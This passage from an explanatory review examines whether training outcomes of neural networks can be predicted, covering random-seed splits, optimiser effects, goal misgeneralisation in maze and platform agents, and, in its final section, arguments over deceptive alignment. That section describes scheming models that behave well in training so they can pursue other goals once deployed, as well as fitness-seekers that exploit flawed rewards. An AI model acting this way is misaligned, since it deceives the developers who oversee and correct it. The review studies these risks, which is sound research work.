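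The networks were also trained to copy statements, and the kind of statement affected how often they learned the hierarchical rule. All 50 runs failed to learn it when none of the statements had a clause in the middle, like the one in the dog example, but most runs learned it when all of them did. With fewer than five sentence structures among the copied statements, networks memorised the structures instead of learning a general rule. With five to 20, training was often unstable, and with 50 or more, networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

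Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied how such splits change with network size. They trained transformers on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each size. At many sizes, the accuracies formed a low cluster and a high one. The high cluster appeared abruptly once the network had enough layers or attention heads, but the share of successful runs then rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network of each size could easily mistake this gradual rise for a sudden new ability.

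The split also appeared in a larger language model. Zhao and colleagues took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued training it 80 times. When multiple-choice questions made up a tenth of the data, some runs learned to give answers in the required format and others scored close to zero. A model three times as large learned the format in every run. The smaller model's training losses formed a single cluster, so they did not reveal the split.

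### Predicting a probability

When runs split like this, their average can be misleading. If 70 percent of runs score 100 and the rest score 0, the average of 70 describes none of them. A theory that does not use the seed should instead give a probability for each mechanism, and testing that probability takes many runs. If a mechanism has probability p, the share of n independent runs that learn it has a standard error of

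√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a mechanism emerges with a probability of 30 percent, its observed share across 20 runs has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a share of 20 or 40 percent would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 84 runs.

Some of the evidence is weak because it comes from few runs. Li and colleagues gradually lengthened the training sequences and found no obvious effect on which algorithm GPT-2 networks learned. Two of the five networks learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity algorithm. With five runs, the standard error of these proportions is about 22 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a large change in the odds of learning either algorithm.

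If 20 out of 20 runs learn the same mechanism, a rival could still have a probability of up to about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For the 100 networks that Wang and Murfet steered towards counting brackets, that limit is about 3 percent.

The prediction also has to specify what varies between runs. A theory that uses a run's starting weights can sometimes predict the outcome much better than a general probability can, as it did for the frequencies of neurons in modular addition. But when the order of the data decides the outcome, as it did in some of the shuffling networks, a theory would also have to account for that order.

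### How Adam and Muon change the steps

Adam divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. Without its running averages, Adam becomes sign descent, in which every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. If two weights have gradients of 4 and 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.001, gradient descent moves them by 0.004 and 0.00001, while sign descent moves both by 0.001.

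Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales the update for each weight matrix so that all its modes (the components in its singular value decomposition) have a strength of approximately 1. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version that makes every strength exactly 1 and has no momentum, so it doesn't carry over part of earlier updates.

Its effect is easiest to see in the two-layer linear network. Under gradient flow, a mode's first-layer strength b grows at a rate c(s − a), where c is its second-layer strength, a = bc and s is the target for a. Simplified Muon replaces this rate with 1 for as long as a is below s, and does the same for c. Starting from almost zero, this gives

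b = c = t and a = t²

so the network finishes learning a mode at time √s. For modes with s = 4 and s = 1, both strengths grow equally until t = 1. The weak mode is then complete, while the strong one is only a quarter learned and finishes at t = 2. Muon therefore removes the plateaus of gradient flow and reverses the order in which the network completes the modes.

Dragutinović and colleagues find that simplified Muon makes all the heads in linear attention grow together instead of one at a time. In a simulation with 20 heads and inputs that varied along two directions, Muon used every head, while gradient descent used only as many as the task needed.

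The results for Adam are less complete. Sign descent follows the same equations as simplified Muon in a diagonal linear network, where each mode has its own weights. In a general network, rescaling individual weights can mix the modes, so the calculation no longer applies. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that, in trained transformers, Muon produces weight matrices with nearly equal singular values, while Adam's are uneven.

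### When equal steps help and when they hurt

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, prove that the choice of optimiser can change the function a network learns. In their dataset, one class forms a single cluster on the left of a plane, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent. In a two-layer ReLU network, gradient flow turns every neuron towards the horizontal direction, which produces the vertical line. Sign descent takes equally large steps in both directions even though the vertical signal is weaker, so some neurons point diagonally and the boundary bends. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights and a simplified loss, but networks trained with the usual loss and Adam behaved similarly.

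The researchers then compared Adam with SGD on data with shortcuts. In one task, a coloured patch revealed the class of a handwritten digit during training, and they swapped the colours in the test. In another, each image showed a digit that usually matched the label and a vehicle that always did. In the last task, an easy bit usually matched the label, while a harder rule on eight bits always gave the correct label.

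| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with swapped patch colours | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit-vehicle images, accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| The same after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Accuracy on the bit task | 89.6% | 97.9% |

The third row suggests that the network trained with SGD had learned something about the vehicles but that its last layer made little use of it. The network trained with Adam had learned more about them, but it also relied heavily on the digits before retraining.

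Dragutinović and colleagues, however, found cases where SGD resisted shortcuts better than both Adam and Muon. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that revealed the answer. When the pixel's position indicated a different digit from the one drawn, the network trained by SGD mostly followed the drawn digit, while the one trained by Muon mostly followed the pixel. As they made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage and Muon did better. This is what the linear theory suggests, because SGD favours the stronger signal, whether that is the intended one or the shortcut.

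In the routing task of Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, a shared middle layer learns fastest because it receives a learning signal from many pathways. Simplified Muon removes this advantage by rescaling the update. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output on only 14 of the 49 combinations. The networks trained with SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one trained with SGD gave the right answers on the other 35 combinations. The theory therefore explains both why the network generalises under SGD and why it should fail to do so under simplified Muon.

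Their transformer experiment is less conclusive. Networks were trained to count round a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested on steps of −2. The network trained by SGD handled the new step almost as well as the familiar step of 2, while those trained by Muon, Adam or AdamW did not. But SGD training also failed when the researchers used the usual classification loss, normalised the signals between layers, added ordinary neuron layers or made the attention heads smaller. Most practical transformers have the first three of these features, so SGD's success may not carry over to them.

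Another test supports the explanation based on the order of learning. When the researchers unfroze the weights one head at a time, AdamW did much better on the new step, though its success depended strongly on the learning rate. Presenting the steps in a planned order did not improve Muon's results.

Optimisers are also hard to compare on large language models because they can reach very different losses. *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) found that SGD with momentum and Muon reached almost the same accuracy, about 91.5 percent, on a standard image task. But on a language model with 1.34 billion parameters, SGD's loss on held-out text was 6.22 and Muon's was 3.22. With losses so far apart, a difference in mechanism might only mean that one network had learned much less. Gradient flow is also a poor guide to how large language models are trained.

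### The optimiser as part of the hypothesis

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers should choose optimisers for the solutions they tend to produce as well as for their speed. The optimiser limits which functions training can reach among those the architecture can represent.

One of their examples is an optimiser that multiplies each weight's step by a power of the weight's own size. Small weights then hardly move, so training tends to leave many weights near zero. Changing the architecture can have the same effect. Suppose a positive weight w is stored as p², and gradient flow trains p. Then

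dw/dt = 2p dp/dt = −4w ∂L/∂w

which is gradient flow on w with the speed multiplied by 4w. This is why the diagonal networks of Woodworth and colleagues favoured solutions with few nonzero weights. Pascanu and colleagues accept that a change of architecture may often do the same job as a change of optimiser. For prediction, this means that neither the architecture nor the optimiser is enough on its own.

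They also trained a network on three scrambled versions of a digit task, one after another, using SGD, AdamW or Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how weights affect one another. From the same starting weights, the network trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks, and its internal signals occupied fewer dimensions. Like Shampoo, Muon rescales whole matrices, but its simplified version gave the hidden layer more dimensions than SGD did in the routing task. The studies used different tasks and measures, but the contrast shows that predicting a solution from the general type of optimiser is risky.

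### Large steps and noisy gradients

A large learning rate can put some solutions out of reach. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum and h is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 5, the distance halves at every step. With h = 25, it grows by half each time, so training cannot settle there, although gradient flow could. Smaller steps also have an effect. David Barrett and Benoit Dherin showed that gradient descent approximately follows gradient flow on a modified loss,

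L + (η/4)|∇L|²

which favours regions where the gradient is small.

Noise from small batches may have a similar influence. Pascanu and colleagues describe the common view that this noise keeps training out of narrow minima, which would explain why networks trained with small batches often generalise better than those trained with full batches. But the curvature of a minimum doesn't reliably indicate which mechanism the network has learned, because in a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it changes the curvature without changing the function.

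Too much noise can also hide a feature completely. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) analyses how an idealised learner with imprecise gradients learns sparse parity. The learner can detect a product of k bits among D only if its number of distinct features, multiplied by the number of fresh examples used for each gradient, reaches about D^(k−1), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For three bits among 100, the product must be about 10,000, so a learner using 100 examples per gradient would need about 100 features.

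Muon can also amplify noise. Once a mode is almost learned, its gradient is mostly noise, but simplified Muon still takes a full-sized step. In simulations, the mode's strength then oscillated around its target.

The predicted order of learning in linear networks seems to hold under moderate noise, which mostly delayed the stages in the experiments described earlier, but it does not hold under Muon. The type of feature learned has been more stable, at least in modular addition, where Wang and colleagues obtained similar results with AdamW after adjusting the weight decay. But Tian's experiments with Adam showed that even in modular addition, the learning rate can determine whether a network memorises or generalises when it is near the boundary between the two.

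## Can the goal of a simple trained agent be predicted from its training?

In reinforcement learning, the network's behavior affects which training examples it gets, unlike in the experiments so far. The network, called an agent, observes its situation and chooses an action, which affects what it observes next. Its policy is the rule that gives each action a probability. Some actions lead to rewards, but nobody shows the agent which actions are right.

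Policy gradient methods change the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. Suppose that only one of two actions earns a reward of 1, and that an agent with a single weight w takes this action with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−w))

The expected reward is P, so gradient flow gives

dw/dt = P(1 − P)

This rate is 0.25 when P = 0.5 but only about 0.01 when P = 0.01, because an agent that rarely tries the rewarded action gets little evidence that it leads to reward.

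Researchers describe agents as having goals, which they infer from the agents' choices in new situations, so the prediction is about a goal instead of a mechanism. An agent can earn the same reward in training by pursuing any of several goals, just as a lookup table and a rotation can both fit the same sums.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first explicit experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In one experiment, an agent was trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end and usually ignored the coin. Another agent was trained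 in a maze with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

Slightly more varied training can prevent this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere, though no theory had predicted that figure.

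An agent that scores low in a new situation may have misgeneralised its goal, or it may be unable to act competently there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also measures how well agents achieve the suspected unintended goal. In one of its tasks, agents are rewarded only for opening chests, which requires keys. The test levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting keys for their own sake.

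### The same training, different choices

Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went for the gem, as if they had learned the colour and not the shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They first fixed a flaw in the original test, which shrank the images so much that lines disappeared about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time.

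Most of the first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. The agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that some agents had learned to find the yellow line mainly through the red channel and others mainly through the green one. Both channels work equally well in training, and only the random seed differed between runs.

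In a test of this, agents chose between a red and a green line on a black background. They split roughly evenly, and this choice explained 56 percent of the variation in how often they preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the channel accounts for much but not all of the behaviour. Exceptions were rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

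### A score for each object

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict such choices from an agent's whole training history. Their agents see a picture of an 8 × 8 maze. An agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and loses 0.1 for every other step. The goal has one of three colours (black, blue or red) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), which makes 12 possible goals.

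Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red and black goals. This gave 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents. They trained another 190 with distractors, extra objects that earned no reward, for a total of 298. For the tests, they added one colour and two shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced every pair in 100 mazes, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first, if any.

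The choices could have been erratic, since training never rewarded the agents for choosing one goal over another. Brown and Young checked whether a single score V for each object could describe them. In this model, the agent chooses A over B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)))

If the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C. For each agent, the scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs and used to predict the rest. The scores identified the more frequently chosen object in 89.7 percent of the held-out pairs that were not near-ties. Each agent's choices were therefore largely consistent, but this does not show that they can be predicted from training, because the scores came from the agent's own choices.

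The scores showed three main patterns:

- Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, which was also the colour of the walls, the weakest. However, an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.
- Early preferences persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds.
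- Shared features blocked new ones. After training on red diamonds and then on red crosses, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

The first pattern may not hold for other networks or objects, since the agents in the yellow-line experiments mostly followed colour.

### Latent policy gradients

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young replace the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulate how training would change them. They call the method latent policy gradients. It has five steps:

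1. Describe each object by a list φ with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each one it lacks. The object's value is V = φ·Sw, where w holds the ten numbers. The matrix S makes some features easier to learn than others and allows training on one feature to affect the value of another.
2. Assume that, in a maze with one object, the agent reaches it with probability P = e^V/(1 + e^V).
3. Simulate a training stage by taking 100 steps of gradient ascent on P + τh(P). The entropy h(P) is largest at P = 0.5 and zero at P = 0 and P = 1, so a larger τ gives a less reliable agent.
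4. Start any second stage from the w that the first stage produced.
5. Adjust S, τ and the starting value of w until the simulated choices match the real ones as closely as possible. This means fitting 57 numbers, which all 298 agents share.

Without a distractor, the simulated training follows

dw/dt = (1 − τV) P(1 − P) Sᵀφ

The factor P(1 − P) also appears in the two-action example. Learning stops when V reaches 1/τ, which is about 1.43 for the fitted τ of 0.698. At that value, the agent reaches its goal 81 percent of the time.

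During a stage, w always moves along the same direction, Sᵀφ. Training on a goal g therefore changes the value of any feature or object o by

(1/τ − V(g)) × M(o, g)/M(g, g)

where M(o, g) measures the similarity of o and g by adding up the entries of SSᵀ for their features. The first factor is how much further the goal's value has to rise. The second is the share of that rise that o receives.

The table applies this formula to Brown and Young's fitted matrix. For simplicity, all values start at zero and each stage continues until learning stops.

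| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

All three patterns appear here. After training on red diamonds, a red cross already has a value of 0.60, so the second stage has to raise it by only 0.83 instead of 1.43, and crosses gain less. Diamonds keep nearly all their value because training on red crosses hardly affects them. The last two rows also reproduce an order effect that Brown and Young observed when two goals shared a feature. Blocking in animal conditioning is a similar effect, and a 1972 model of conditioning by Robert Rescorla helped inspire the method. Pathways in linear networks compete in the same way, because whichever reduces the error first leaves less for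 the others to learn.

### What the model predicts

Brown and Young measured the mismatch between predicted and actual choice frequencies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They also tested simpler versions of the model.

| Model | All agents | Held-out training histories | Two-stage agents, fitted on one-stage agents | Agents with distractors, fitted on agents without |
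|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The model is useful. Fitting a separate value for every feature of every agent directly to that agent's choices takes 2,980 numbers and still leaves a mismatch of 0.125. The full model also predicted two-stage agents fairly well, although it wasn't fitted to any. But accounting for the order of the stages usually improved the predictions very little, so the order effects are either a small part of the total or not well captured.

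The model identified the preferred object in 87.7 percent of pairs, or 79.0 percent when Brown and Young ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object. When the model used only the last training stage, the figures were 77.3 and 71.7 percent. All these percentages come from the data used for fitting, but the mismatch was hardly larger for held-out training histories, so overfitting is probably not a serious problem.

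Brown and Young designed the equations to explain patterns they had already seen, and they fitted the 57 numbers to agents' choices. The model predicts how agents with new training histories will choose when those histories recombine familiar colours and shapes in the same mazes. It cannot predict how strongly a new shape would affect an agent, because the entries of S for that shape have to come from observed choices. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single seed. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, some of the remaining mismatch could be chance, but estimating how much would require repeated runs.

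A preference score does not show that the agent has an internal goal, because an agent that represents a target and plans a route to it could score the same as one that reacts to patches of red. The scores also depend on which features researchers choose to describe. "Prefers yellow" seemed a good description of the earlier agents, but many of them turned out to rely on one colour channel. Evidence for an internal goal would have to come from inside the network, for example from a signal that redirects the agent when researchers change it. Brown and Young point to work by Ulisse Mini and others, who looked for such circuits in a maze-solving agent.

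### Do agents learn simpler goals first?

Another way to predict an agent's goal is to assume it will be the simplest one that earns the reward. The argument, which resembles the volume hypothesis, is that simpler goals fill more of weight space. Running to the end of a level seems simpler than looking for a coin, and Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues suggested that a preference for simplicity is the main cause of goal misgeneralisation.

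Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) make this more precise in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* by extending singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. They replace the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one. They use the theory to predict that regret will fall in sudden drops, and that the learning coefficient, their measure of complexity, will rise at each drop.

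They tested this with a simulated mouse in an open 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in 40 percent of episodes and in a random square in the rest. Training typically went through three phases. They estimated the learning coefficient in each phase for 25 networks.

| Phase | Behaviour | Average learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
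| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

If training had stopped in the second phase, the mouse would have looked like another agent with the wrong goal. The simpler behaviour came first, as predicted. But Elliott and colleagues measured the learning coefficients in trained networks rather than calculating them beforehand, and the theory did not predict which behaviours would appear or when. Its proofs concern a probability distribution over weights, and how that distribution relates to gradient descent is still an open problem. The proofs also assume that an agent can never earn more than the best expected reward through luck, which is true in a grid without random events.

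Learning speed could explain the same order. Moving up and left always helps when the cheese is in the corner, so training strongly reinforces those moves from the start. The experiment does not distinguish this explanation from one based on simplicity.

The reward's dependence on time also matters. Reaching the cheese in T steps earns γ^(T − 1), where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose the cheese is in the corner and the mouse is ten squares away along the top row. With γ = 0.98, going straight there earns 0.83, while the first-phase policy, which wastes half its moves on the wall, earns 0.68 on average. With γ = 0.99, the figures are 0.91 and 0.83, so leaving the first phase gains less. The networks did take longer to reach the second phase with the higher γ. When the cheese was in the corner in 30 or 40 percent of episodes, they skipped the second phase and went directly from the first phase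 to seeking the cheese.

The other experiments show that simplicity alone cannot determine an agent's goal. Detecting a yellow line through the red channel is presumably about as simple as detecting it through the green one, so simplicity does not explain why different seeds gave different preferences. Brown and Young's agents also valued different objects after the same final stage if their first stages had differed, which could not be predicted by finding the simplest goal compatible with the final stage.

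### Solvable models of reinforcement learning

Some models of reinforcement learning are simple enough to solve. *The RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts the teacher-student model. The student is a single neuron that makes T left-or-right decisions about random inputs in each episode, and a teacher neuron defines the correct decisions. In the main example, the student receives a reward only if all T decisions are correct. Each rewarded episode pushes the student's weights towards the decisions it made.

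As in the supervised version, overlaps are enough to describe training when there are many inputs. Here there are only two overlaps, the student's with the teacher and the student's with itself. The resulting equations closely matched a simulation with 900 inputs and 12 decisions per episode. They also explain why learning starts slowly. If the student's weights are at 90 degrees to the teacher's, each decision is right half the time, so the student gets all 12 right and is rewarded in only one episode in 4,096. At 60 degrees, two thirds of the decisions are right, and one episode in 130 is rewarded. At 30 degrees, one episode in nine is rewarded.

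Punishing failed episodes does not always help, because it can leave the student stuck at an imperfect solution. Patel and colleagues also found a trade-off between speed and accuracy that depends on how strict the reward condition is, and saw a similar one in the video games Bossfight and Pong. But in the teacher-student model, the student's decisions never affect its next input, and there is only one teacher, so the student has no rival goal to learn.

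Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, do allow actions to affect later observations. They study a controller K that steers a system towards zero:

x(next) = Ax + BKx

Here x is the system's state, A describes how the state changes without control, and B describes how the control affects it. The cost is the sum of the squares of the state's components over H steps. Training uses only a few starting states, so many controllers reach the lowest possible cost from those states but behave differently from one another when started elsewhere.

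Suppose the state has two components, training always starts from (1, 0), and the control is simply added to the state. If the uncontrolled system stays where it is, training never visits a state with a nonzero second component. The controller then does nothing when it starts from (0, 1). If the uncontrolled system instead swaps its two components at every step, the untrained controller lets it visit (0, 1) as well. With a suitable learning rate, the trained controller then removes most of an unseen start at (0, 1) in one step, leaving a fraction of

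2/(H + 2)

This is a half for H = 2 and a tenth for H = 18.

In both cases, the controller with the smallest sum of squared weights would do nothing from (0, 1). Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights in linear regression, but not here, because the controller's early mistakes provide extra training data. Razin and colleagues prove that a controller started at zero never learns to act on directions that training does not visit. For randomly chosen systems, they prove only that the first training step helps somewhat with unseen starts, but full training helped much more in their simulations.

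This theory predicts an agent's skill more than its goal. A controller that fails from a new starting state has not learned what to do there, whereas the CoinRun agent was competent but ran to the wrong place. The theory also uses gradients computed from the system's known equations, while most agents are trained with gradients estimated from sampled rewards.

Razin and colleagues tested the role of exploration on a simulated pendulum and quadcopter, using ReLU networks as controllers. Both systems fall when the controller does little, so early in training they dropped below their starting positions. As expected, the trained networks performed almost perfectly from lower positions that they had not started from in training. For the quadcopter, performance varied with the distance from the training positions.

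## Could such predictions anticipate the goals of large language models?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions, and use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks or giving answers that people like. The resulting model often behaves as if it had goals, and more than one goal could explain the same good behaviour. *What goals will AIs have?* lists candidates that include a distorted version of the goals the developers wrote down, reward itself, and proxies that were correlated with reward during training. Safety researchers worry most about deceptive alignment, or scheming, in which a model has some unrelated long-term goal and behaves well in training only so that it can pursue that goal later.

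To predict a model's goals before training it, a theorist would first have to define the candidate goals precisely enough to tell them apart. "Wants reward" would have to become a claim about how the network computes its choices, or at least about what it does in situations that training did not include. The theorist would also have to calculate in advance how easily training produces each candidate. The theory would have to hold through every stage of training, because each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced.

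The last requirement has some precedents in small models. Exact solutions exist for linear networks that start with knowledge from an earlier task, and latent policy gradients track a maze agent through two stages. But no theory does this for a language model, so most of the debate consists of general arguments about which solutions training tends to produce.

### Counting goals

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and others described networks that search internally for options that score well on an objective they represent. Training might give a network a different objective from the one its developers used. A counting argument is an attempt to estimate how likely this is. According to the version in *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), if there are many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

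Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies this reasoning to deceptive goals. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, but almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer to earn the same reward. Carlsmith therefore gives scheming substantial weight, though he admits that the argument is not especially principled.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody that applies the same reasoning to addition. A network learning to add four-digit numbers faces 100 million possible pairs, each with 19,999 possible answers. If it trains on 992 pairs, the number of functions that fit them all has about 430 million digits, and practically all of those functions are wrong on most other pairs. The reasoning would predict that networks never generalise, yet they do. Belrose and Pope also cite experiments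 in which researchers deliberately trained networks to get the training examples right and the test examples wrong, so networks generalise even though they can represent the bad functions.

The parody is a good objection to counting functions, but its conclusion is sometimes true. Wang and colleagues' modular-addition network memorised without weight decay and generalised with a little of it. The same number of functions fit the data in both cases, so counting them cannot explain either outcome.

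In the discussion that followed, Hubinger and others argued for counting programs or weight settings instead. Suppose a program is a string of 100 bits. If 10 bits are enough to specify a rule, the other 90 can take any values, so 2⁹⁰ strings produce that rule. If a rule takes 60 bits to specify, only 2⁴⁰ strings produce it, fewer by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Counted this way, simple rules that generalise can easily outnumber complicated ones that don't, so the parody fails.

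This version resembles the solution-volume accounts, which did better than chance on small networks but missed the effects of initialisation and of the training path. It depends on how much of weight space deceptive goals occupy, rather than on how many such goals there are, and nobody has measured that volume for any goal in a language model.

### How much simpler is a deceptive goal?

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that deceptive goals are simpler, in the sense that a shorter program can express what the weights compute. Hubinger assumes that all the candidate models have the same knowledge of the world and the same planning procedure, and differ only in their goals. A model with exactly its developers' goals must store a complicated goal, while a deceptive model can store any long-term goal, including a very short one, and work out the desired behaviour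 from its knowledge of the training process. This takes extra computation for every answer, so Hubinger thinks a preference for faster models would count against deception.

Carlsmith tries to estimate how many parameters (weights) a simpler goal would save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 percent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters. But a schemer also has to understand honesty, if only to imitate it, so a simpler goal saves only some of the parameters that point to the concept used as the goal. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits can pick out any one. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

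Whether saving 50 parameters is significant depends on why simplicity matters. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler goal frees parameters for other uses, and on that view the saving is negligible. Under singular learning theory, it could matter far more. If each of the 50 parameters must have a precise value, together they can add as much as 25 to the learning coefficient. With a trillion training examples, the complexity term in the free energy can then differ by 25 × ln(10¹²), or about 690. At equal loss, that favours the simpler goal by odds of about 10³⁰⁰ to one, but the advantage would disappear if the more complex goal had an average loss just 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ lower. The theory also describes a posterior that gradient descent often fails to reach.

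Program length is also a poor guide to what small networks learn easily. The product x₁x₂x₃ takes less code than x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, but networks need far more training steps to learn the product. Other theories in earlier sections measured simplicity by degree, number of units or size of the weights, and these measures can rank the same solutions differently. Simon and colleagues list finding the right notion of complexity as an open problem, and ask whether training minimises any single one.

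One small-network result bears fairly directly on deception. Belrose and Pope argue that networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on subtle evidence that it has left training. Abbe and colleagues' experiments contain a simple version of this contrast. Let x₁ be 1 in training and −1 afterwards, and let x₂ be the desired behaviour. A network that behaves well in training and does the opposite afterwards computes x₁x₂. The minimum-degree rule is x₂, which gives the desired behaviour in both cases, and most of the networks they tested were biased towards it.

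That counts against a switch that training has to build directly. It is much less informative about Hubinger's schemer, which works out from its goal when to stop cooperating instead of relying on a stored switch. The bit experiments contain nothing like a planner, so they can't show whether the low-degree bias would apply to one.

### Does the path lead to deception?

Hubinger makes a separate argument for the case in which the path of training matters. Early in training, a model picks up proxies, such as going right in CoinRun. Hubinger assumes that developers eventually use tasks so varied that only a model that understands the training objective can do well. There are then several ways to improve:

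- Training can correct the proxies one by one until they match the objective. Each correction brings a smaller gain than the last.
- It can replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's own understanding of the objective. The pointer has to be exactly right, which may again take many small corrections.
- It can turn a proxy into a long-term goal. If the model already understands the training process, it can work out that behaving well now will serve that goal later, and its performance improves at once.

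Hubinger considers the third route, deception, the shortest. Once a model is deceptive, its goal no longer affects its performance, so training puts little pressure on that goal to change.

A long-term goal, knowledge of the training process and the ability to plan help with deception only in combination, like the three bits in x₁x₂x₃ in the sparse-bit tasks. If training had to find all three before the loss could fall, the initial signal would be very weak. Hubinger assumes that two of them already exist because they help with other things, which would make the third as easy to find as a single bit. So his argument depends heavily on the order in which the model acquires them. But the analogy gives no numerical estimate for a language model, and it doesn't show whether making a goal long-term is one small change to the weights.

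Hubinger leans slightly towards the view that the training path matters little, citing grokking and the work of Mingard and colleagues. Later results weaken both pieces of evidence, since the learning rate can determine whether a network groks, and the initialisation can change the test accuracy of networks that fit the same data. As evidence that the path does matter, Hubinger cites the finding that copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data generalised very differently, which is consistent with the splits between random seeds described earlier.

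Hubinger also gives the example of a network that could classify shapes by colour or by form and always uses colour, but the maze agents in the previous section show that this bias is not universal.

### Motivations that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) starts from what training rewards. It treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the model's actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. To judge a motivation, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal diagram and ask how much pursuing that motivation would increase its influence once the model is in use.

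Three kinds of motivation score highest. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something else closely tied to being selected. A schemer wants something it can get only after being selected. A kludge is a mixture of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the user, which together earn the maximum reward. The motivation developers intended usually scores lower because reward signals have flaws that a model can exploit.

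At the optimum, all three kinds behave identically in training, so Mallen and Shlegeris need what they call implicit priors to choose among them. These include simplicity, speed, the number of possible goals and the habits a model brings from pretraining. Small-network theory would have to help with these priors, and their model does not determine how much weight each one deserves.

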